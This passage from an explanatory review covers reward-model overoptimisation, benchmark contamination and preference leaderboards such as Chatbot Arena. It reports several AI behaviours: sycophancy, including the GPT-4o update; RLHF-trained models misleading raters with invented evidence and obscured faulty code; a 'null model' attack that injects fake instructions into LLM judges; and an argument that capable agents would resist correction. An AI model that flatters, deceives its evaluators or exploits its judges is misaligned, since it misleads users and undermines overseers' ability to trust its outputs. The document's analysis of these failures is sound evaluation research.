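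*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with five proxies and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some experiments, a quarter of the labels were made wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the proxies eliminated over-optimisation. The final gold score was about 30 per cent higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. Averaging also helped, but over-optimisation still occurred with noisy labels.

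In RL, ensembles alone reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. This is the best experimental evidence for any of the remedies here, though Coste and colleagues used small models and, again, a gold model instead of people.

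Their five proxies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, so they could easily share faults. Eisenstein et al. (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles work better when their members also differ in pretraining. Even then, some exploits survived because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the result approaches that of optimising the members' average reward, and averaging cancels independent errors but not shared biases. For example, if all raters favour long answers, adding more reward models trained on their votes won't remove that bias.

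### Choosing at random from the best

A quantiliser, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising a reward, picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary answers, ranked by the proxy. This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as before. Choosing from the top tenth can therefore cause, on average, at most ten times as much harm as ordinary answers do, however badly the proxy errs. The divergence from ordinary behaviour is log(1/q), or 2.3 nats for the top tenth. Best-of-10 also makes no answer more than ten times as likely.

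The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis applies directly because they also average over the top fraction by score. When errors are heavy-tailed, reducing q first improves performance on the true goal and then worsens it, so the developer still has to choose q. The limit is also relative, so a tenfold increase that is acceptable for a negligible harm may be unacceptable for a moderate one.

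### Does general-purpose AI need a fixed limit?

Maier and colleagues base their call for a limit on optimisation on this theory. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are finite. The objective also doesn't fully capture what the developer wants. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of this discrepancy, which nobody can know because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that harm is a plausible default and that nobody can tell in advance where it begins. Developers could limit optimisation by stopping training early with a safety margin, or by restricting the model's capacity.

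The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they establish little, since a proxy with normal, independent errors is also imperfect and yet stays useful under any amount of optimisation. The step to harm as the default is weaker, because an error distribution with an unknown tail doesn't necessarily have a heavy one. Maier and colleagues reply that a discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't measure the tail. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, although dependent errors could still cause harm.

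Researchers can sometimes estimate how far a proxy can be optimised before the true goal suffers. Gao and colleagues predicted a curve well beyond their data, and Aouad and colleagues related the achievable gain to the number of comparisons. Both predictions relied on a gold model that the researchers could consult at will. A goal that nobody can write down may still be measurable, for instance by paying experts to judge a sample of answers, but for long or difficult work expert judgement may itself be a poor proxy. But Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising, and a curve fitted before such a collapse would not predict it.

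The proposed limit is hard to set, because a safety margin requires at least a rough idea of where the danger begins. KL divergence can't serve as a common unit, because it increases at such different rates under RL and best-of-n. Restricting the language model's capacity would have done little in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where both model sizes peaked at almost the same point, though a larger reward model did help.

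A fixed limit on optimisation could be justified if finding the limit by trial risks harm that can't be undone. If a chatbot's answers get worse, the developer can go back to an earlier version, so monitoring is enough. Maier and colleagues expect the failure of general-purpose systems to be irreversible, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong objective would have reason to resist correction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports part of this argument by proving that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. If those conditions hold, developers would need to stop optimising before they saw any decline. But that conclusion depends on the premise that the agent would resist correction, which the theorems on tails neither assume nor prove.

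## 2023–2026: test questions found in the training data

A developer can spoil a benchmark by training a model on its questions, even without ever training on its score. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where many benchmarks are posted, often with their answers. Contamination includes reworded questions and answers as well as exact copies, whether they are in the training data or in what a model can look up during a test. From about 2023, researchers worried mainly about the training data, and agents that search for answers during a test became a concern more recently.

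### How the questions get in

Test questions enter training data most directly through web pages that reproduce the test. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is available to anyone who collects web text. For some tests, such as SWE-bench, the answers were online before the test was. SWE-bench takes its programming tasks from real bugs in open-source software, and the fixes were already public when the designers collected the bugs.

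Test questions can also enter the training data through material that developers deliberately create or collect. Synthetic data (training text written by a model) may include reworded versions of test questions that the model was trained on. Developers may also fine-tune on question sets that were originally copied from a benchmark.

Developers usually search for test questions by looking for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and delete training documents that share too many with the test. An invented test question might read, "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" Someone could rewrite it as "A baker who sold a dozen loaves before noon sold double that number after lunch. Find the day's total." The answer to both is 36, but the longest run of words they share is "a baker". A filter that looks for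 eight-word runs would miss the rewritten version. Looking for two-word runs would catch it but would also delete most of the web, and neither filter would catch a German translation.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose data anyone can inspect, and finds reworded test questions that had survived the usual filtering. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on reworded questions raised benchmark scores by up to 22 points. Scores also rose by up to 22 points on questions from the same benchmark that had no counterpart in the training set, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. But scores usually didn't rise on related benchmarks, so the models had learned much less than the general skill.

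Comparing meanings catches more overlap than comparing words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is manageable for about five million pairs, but pretraining data are far larger. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) calls it intractable to compare every pretraining document with every benchmark question, and uses a small classifier to estimate the similarity instead. Decontamination would remove the text most similar to the benchmarks, but this method kept the most similar tenth.

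### GSM1k, a fresh twin of GSM8K

People who can't see a model's training data can write a new test and compare the model's scores on the new and old tests, as Recht and colleagues had done for images. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from a language model.

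Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. Other workers then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived that stage, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality check. The researchers dropped another 170 to make the sizes of the answers match GSM8K's, because models do worse with larger numbers.

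A lower score on the new test would mean little if the new problems were harder. Workers trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, workers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests.

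Some later models did worse on GSM1k, by up to 8 per cent. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models showed a drop, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The consistency within families matters because a score of about 80 per cent on 1,205 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a small drop in one model could be chance. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new test, which Zhang and colleagues regard as evidence of Goodhart's law.

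The models whose scores dropped could still do the mathematics. Phi-2's score fell by 6 per cent, but it solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

To test whether memorisation explained the drops, the researchers measured how readily each model would reproduce GSM8K's test items:

(1/c) Σ log p(token | preceding text)

Here c is the number of characters in the item, which makes long and short items comparable. The value is higher when a model assigns a higher probability to the exact wording, as it would after training on it. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

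This suggests that memorisation is part of the explanation, but the exceptions show that a few leaked questions are neither necessary nor sufficient for an inflated score. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest value and its fine-tuned version the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, had high values and almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a fairly low value. Its training used a reward model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught it GSM8K's lines of reasoning without showing it the questions. Developers can also fit a model to a test by collecting training data similar to the test, or by choosing the version of the model that scores best on it.

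### Practising the form of the test

A newly written twin of a benchmark has the same format as the original, so it can't reveal an advantage that comes from practising the format. A pupil who works through past papers hasn't seen this year's questions, but will probably do better than an equally able pupil who has never taken such a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the equivalent in language models "training on the test task". In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, they show that it distorts comparisons, though they don't consider it cheating. It includes adding question-and-answer material to pretraining and choosing the data mixture by benchmark results, as the K2 Team did.

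They tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then fitted this formula to each set of scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θN

C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c₀, and then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore how much higher newer models score than older ones with the same computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

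The researchers then trained all the models on the same data for each test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the practice to only some copies of the older models, and those copies scored 9 and 22 points higher than the unpractised ones. Giving both groups further practice removed the gaps. The second experiment used the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag, where the model's answer is normally whichever of four options it rates as the most likely continuation. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the four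 options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so a better grasp of multiple-choice questions explains the result more easily.

The finding also affects claims about emergence, in which models seem to gain an ability suddenly once they reach a certain size. With more training on the task, the jump gradually disappeared, and small models began to show the ability too.

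Newer models could still be better overall, because accuracy rose with computing power even after the adjustment, and developers were using more of it. A user may also prefer a model that handles a task without extra training. But the 19 points mostly reflected practice for the test rather than better mathematical reasoning.

### Random rewards and MATH-500

In 2025, researchers found that contamination partly explained why Qwen models improve when trained with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever raised the score must already have been in the model. Shao and colleagues pointed to the model's habit of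 writing out its reasoning as computer code, which became more frequent during training. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another possible source. When they gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can't guess the exact numbers and conditions of half the problems in a test. On a test published after the Qwen model was released, it completed none of the questions exactly.

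Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, and repeated the RL experiments. Only correct rewards produced a consistent improvement. The evidence that even random rewards improve reasoning had come mainly from Qwen models and tests such as MATH-500, so these results undermined most of it. The results don't show how many of the 21.4 points came from memory, because the habit of reasoning in code may also have contributed.

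### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 contamination had also reached SWE-bench, the main test of programming ability. Each task gives the model a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair. The model changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models' training on the solutions.

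The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

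These faults favour models trained on the original repair, because they can reproduce the name the test expects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in 15-turn conversations. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each could reproduce the original repair or the exact task description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so from the identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

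This is convincing evidence that the models were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also points to a possible commercial motive for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised answers, and the faults in the tests would justify retirement even without contamination.

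OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its questioning had found fewer and milder cases there. Within eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the total. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the task.

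### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

In the same month, outsiders found test questions in the published training data of Soofi S, an open German-English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. The data included QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. It also contained reworded questions from the test set of GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, in English and German translation.

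The developers confirmed the finding in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They explain that their software picked the parts of benchmarks labelled "train", which are usually separate from the test questions. GPQA has only a test set, but the website that hosts it labels that set "train" by default. The developers write that checking the label was their responsibility. An audit found the same error with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

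They had not noticed anything during training. QA-base made up about 0.05 per cent of the data in the second phase, and during that phase the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. The 11.1-point gain looked normal beside gains of 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 on the science part of MMLU. Some of it may have been real improvement, but finding out how much would take a second training run without the reworded questions.

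The developers removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison, and published a corrected QA-base. They now check each part of a benchmark against a list based on its original publication, and search the final data for n-grams shared with their tests. The list addresses the cause directly, but the n-gram search is weaker because the questions that caused the problem were reworded and partly translated.

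According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), members of the consortium argued that the episode shows the value of openness, because outsiders could not have found the error in unpublished data. Ellamind, a company in the consortium that helped build the model, also tested it on questions the company had withheld. The consortium reports that this confirmed the other results, but it is weaker evidence than a test by an outsider would be. On the public test HumanEval, Soofi S scored 73.8 and Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model of the same design, scored 72.2. On LBPP, a programming test designed to reduce contamination, Soofi S scored 31.0 and Nemotron scored 38.1. The reversal could have causes other than contamination, but it is a reason to want independent tests.

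### How much the leading models gain

GSM1k is the best evidence that contamination matters little for the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for these models' small drops in score. The models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones, or their developers may filter the training data more carefully. The researchers favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

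The first explanation limits what the result can show. Suppose a model could solve a share s of a test unaided and has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions, easy and hard alike. Then

score = s + m(1 − s)

Memorising a fifth of the answers adds 1 point to the score of a model that could solve 95 per cent of the test unaided, and 12 points to the score of one that could solve 40 per cent. Heavy contamination can therefore produce only a small drop on an easy test. The same amount of contamination could inflate scores much more on a harder test, and developers now compete mainly on hard tests.

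Direct evidence about such tests is scarce. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), the programmer and blogger Jatin Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent on two public programming tests between performance on the problems most similar to pretraining data and on those least similar. Common problems may also be easier, so inflation may not explain the whole gap. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their 2026 programming scores but continued to report the scores.

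### Checks and remedies

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for matching words | Copies of test questions | Rewordings and translations |
| Compare meanings | Rewordings too | Items in data too large to compare in full |
| Ask the model to complete or recite questions | That the model has probably seen them | Questions it has seen but can't recite, and the effect on its score |
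| Write a fresh twin | How far the old score is inflated | Practice with the format, which raises both scores |
| Give every model the same practice | Differences due to practice | Answers that a model has memorised |

Searching the training data for test questions requires access to the data, which most developers of leading models don't give. The other checks don't need that access, but giving models equal practice requires permission to train them.

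A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that the designers of a test put in its files. Developers can delete any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canaries and that designers protect their files with passwords. The string doesn't help when someone copies a question without it, and reworded versions normally omit it.

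Questions written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, so LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with known dates. Its designers have to keep adding questions, and a new problem may still resemble an old one. Changes in difficulty from month to month can also look like differences between models. GSM-Symbolic uses software to generate new versions of old problems with little effort by changing the numbers, but these cover only a small part of what people could ask.

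Even when test questions are kept secret, some models may have had more practice at similar tasks than others. Train-before-test addresses this by giving every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work in which model rankings often differed between related tasks but became more consistent after equal fine-tuning. Because suitable practice questions don't exist for every test, the paper uses a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need them. This made the rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree more closely, which suggests that the scores now depend more on something the two tests share, though that may not be mathematical ability.

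A private test's questions stay out of public text, but testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They assumed that the companies would not train on the questions, but kept a few problems unused in case the companies did. They also promised to publish the test by June 2025 so that others could check it.

Companies make no such promise about their internal tests. In 2026 OpenAI reported 73.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a private programming test, up from 68.5 for GPT-5.4, without saying what the test contained or how it had been checked. Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail, including the faults reviewers found, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the test. He points out that OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench tests fall short of this because the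 company did not publish its verdict on each task. Other developers therefore can't remove the tasks OpenAI judged broken and recalculate their own scores.

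## 2023–2026: leaderboards and judges that score by preference

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, lets its visitors write the questions, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has asked before. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Voting needs no answer key, so the site can compare models on writing letters and giving advice as well as on mathematics. But a vote only records which answer the visitor liked better, and the visitor may not have checked whether it was right.

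The site's operators have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and, most recently, Arena. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

### From votes to ratings

A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators instead give each model a rating R and choose the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable under this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

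P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A model should win 64 per cent of its votes against one rated 100 points lower, and 52 per cent against one rated 17 points lower. Two models that are never compared directly can still be ranked through shared opponents. A single number has to capture each model's strength, as in Recht and colleagues' difficulty model.

### What wins votes besides content

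LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much length and formatting affect votes by adding them to the formula. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that A wins, the new version is

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength, and each z compares the two answers on one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, then normalised. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

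The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the formatting features. If the normalised features are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56 per cent of votes between equally strong models.

Style control ranks the models by β alone. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the formula, which lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7.

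The adjustment may remove too much, because some longer answers are better. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators found that style affected votes differently on search answers than on other tasks, so they used unadjusted ratings for the search leaderboard.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of length. It examined a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. The researchers asked one model to be brief or wordy, and its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. Correcting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

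Agreeing with the user also raises preference scores. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that matching the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. They also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the answer endorsing the mistake still scored higher almost half the time for the hardest misconceptions.

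Votes carry information about ability. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that the quality users perceived in a model was strongly associated with its benchmark results, and that users differed mainly over style. But a developer can raise a model's rating by improving either its ability or its style.

### Models as judges

Collecting human votes is slow, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer instead. Such a judge does the same job as a reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers working on reward models and those working on evaluation metrics study the same faults but hardly cite each other.

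Gehrmann also had models judge whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. The models matched the human labels 70 to 74 per cent of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree about 60 per cent of the time, but two reasoning models agreed 89 per cent of the time. They therefore disagreed with the labels mostly on the same summaries, and adding the second judge would have caught few of the first one's errors. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the labels, since the human raters agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

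A judge can even prefer an answer with no content. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. The text imitates the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge seems to have been given a different question and different answers to compare. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5 per cent, even with the correction for length. The attack was deliberate, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models win this way, but it shows that correcting for a known bias doesn't protect against another kind of exploit.

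Judges also make milder errors of the same sort when nobody is attacking them. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge records of customer-service tasks. It passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts, some of which ended with a polished confirmation although the booking had not gone through. Grading criteria derived from attempts with known outcomes lowered this to 11.5 per cent, but that is a difference of only three attempts.

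### Testing many versions and publishing one

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users then found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes Chatbot Arena's operators, who replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. He also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version for the top of the leaderboard.

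*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before the release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Developers could see the ratings of their private versions and publish only the best. The researchers identified the versions by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

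As with benchmark scores, publishing the best of several equally good versions selects for luck. Suppose each of 27 ratings has a normally distributed error, and let M be the largest error, in units of the standard error. M is below t only if all 27 errors are, which has probability Φ(t)²⁷. Setting this to one half gives Φ(t) = 0.975 and t = 1.95, so M is as likely to be above 1.95 as below it. Its average is slightly higher, because the distribution has a longer upper tail:

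E[M] = ∫ t · 27 φ(t) Φ(t)²⁶ dt ≈ 2.0

Here φ is the standard normal density. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions will therefore appear, on average, about two standard errors better than it is.

The size of a standard error depends on the number of votes. For n votes against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, it is 2/√n in log-odds, or about 347/√n rating points. This gives the following average inflation:

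| Identical versions tested | In standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

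Real versions differ in quality as well as luck. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 10 points and each had 3,000 votes, the highest measured rating would be about 24 points above the average. By the regressional formula, about 17 of those points would reflect voters' actual preference for that version and 7 would be luck. If voters preferred the version for its emoji, collecting more votes would not remove that part of its lead.

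### What the 112 per cent measures

Singh and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on Chatbot Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, of which 0, 30 or 70 per cent came from the Arena. They then tested the results on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and a Llama model as the opponent. The win rates were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent. The last is 26.4 points higher than the first, or 112 per cent in relative terms. Reports often cite this figure as the maximum gain from private testing, which this experiment did not measure.

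The models scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, so the extra training did not improve their general knowledge. It made them better at answering the kinds of prompts that Arena's visitors write, or at giving the kinds of answers the judge prefers.

The paper simulates the effect of private testing but describes the simulation inconsistently. The gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

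The training result matters because some developers receive far more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it, but developers whose models run elsewhere could often request only a fifth of the data. Old prompts are useful because some of them recur, and 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

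### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. LMArena correctly objected that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that ArenaHard involves no human votes. It also correctly pointed out that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, but selection exploits this kind of noise.

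LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent, close to the 38.6 per cent total of Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models.

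The operators' main defence was that new votes after a model's release make the selection effect disappear. New votes do gradually remove inflation caused by luck. If a rating combines 3,000 votes from before release with 2,000 new ones, an inflation of 13 points shrinks to about 8. But new votes don't remove the advantage a model gets from a style that voters like for its own sake. The operators see no fault in that advantage. In a statement reported by The Decoder, they said that helping models to suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing", though whether it is depends on what readers want to learn from the leaderboard.

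Since September 2025 the leaderboard has labelled ratings "preliminary" for models first tested anonymously, until those models have enough new votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The operators have also begun to remove repeated prompts, questions meant to reveal a model's identity, and votes from users with abnormal voting patterns.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing every rating, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private versions without stating a limit. Arena gives their results only to the developer, who may withdraw a version during testing. If a model's rating appears before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the rated and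 released versions are identical, a rule that directly addresses the Llama 4 problem.

### Models trained to win approval

A rater who sees only one answer and has too little time to check it is easier to mislead than a leaderboard voter, who can compare two. Training a model on that rater's approval can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the study compared their judgements of the models' answers before and after RL on human approval.

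Training made people more likely to approve the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1 per cent on the passages and 18.3 per cent on the programming problems. On the passages, the trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people tried.

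The researchers had not asked for deception, and the deception need not have been intentional, since training doesn't penalise errors that raters can't see. People with more time would probably catch more of the errors, but many users spend less than ten minutes on an answer. The raters' judgements also became less accurate, which is worse than a score rising while skill stays the same. A developer who relied on those judgements would have been less likely to notice the problem after training than before.

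On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users too much. Users soon reported that it praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

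The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks did not test for flattery, and the company released the update because the measured results were good. This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the new reward. The trials could not have provided an independent check, because they and the new reward both measured users' approval.

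### Preference leaderboards in 2026

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines human votes with factual accuracy. Software extracts checkable claims from both answers, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison. A weight, 25 per cent by default, determines how much these results count relative to human votes.

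Across about 130,000 text comparisons, 87 per cent of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Preference and accuracy were only weakly correlated, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held steady or gained, Anthropic's and Google's held steady or lost, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply.

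This comes closer to the true goal than style control, because it checks for errors directly instead of discounting features that might hide them. It is still a proxy that a developer could exploit. An answer with one false claim among four scores about 75 per cent, and adding six obvious truths would raise that to 90 per cent without correcting the false one.

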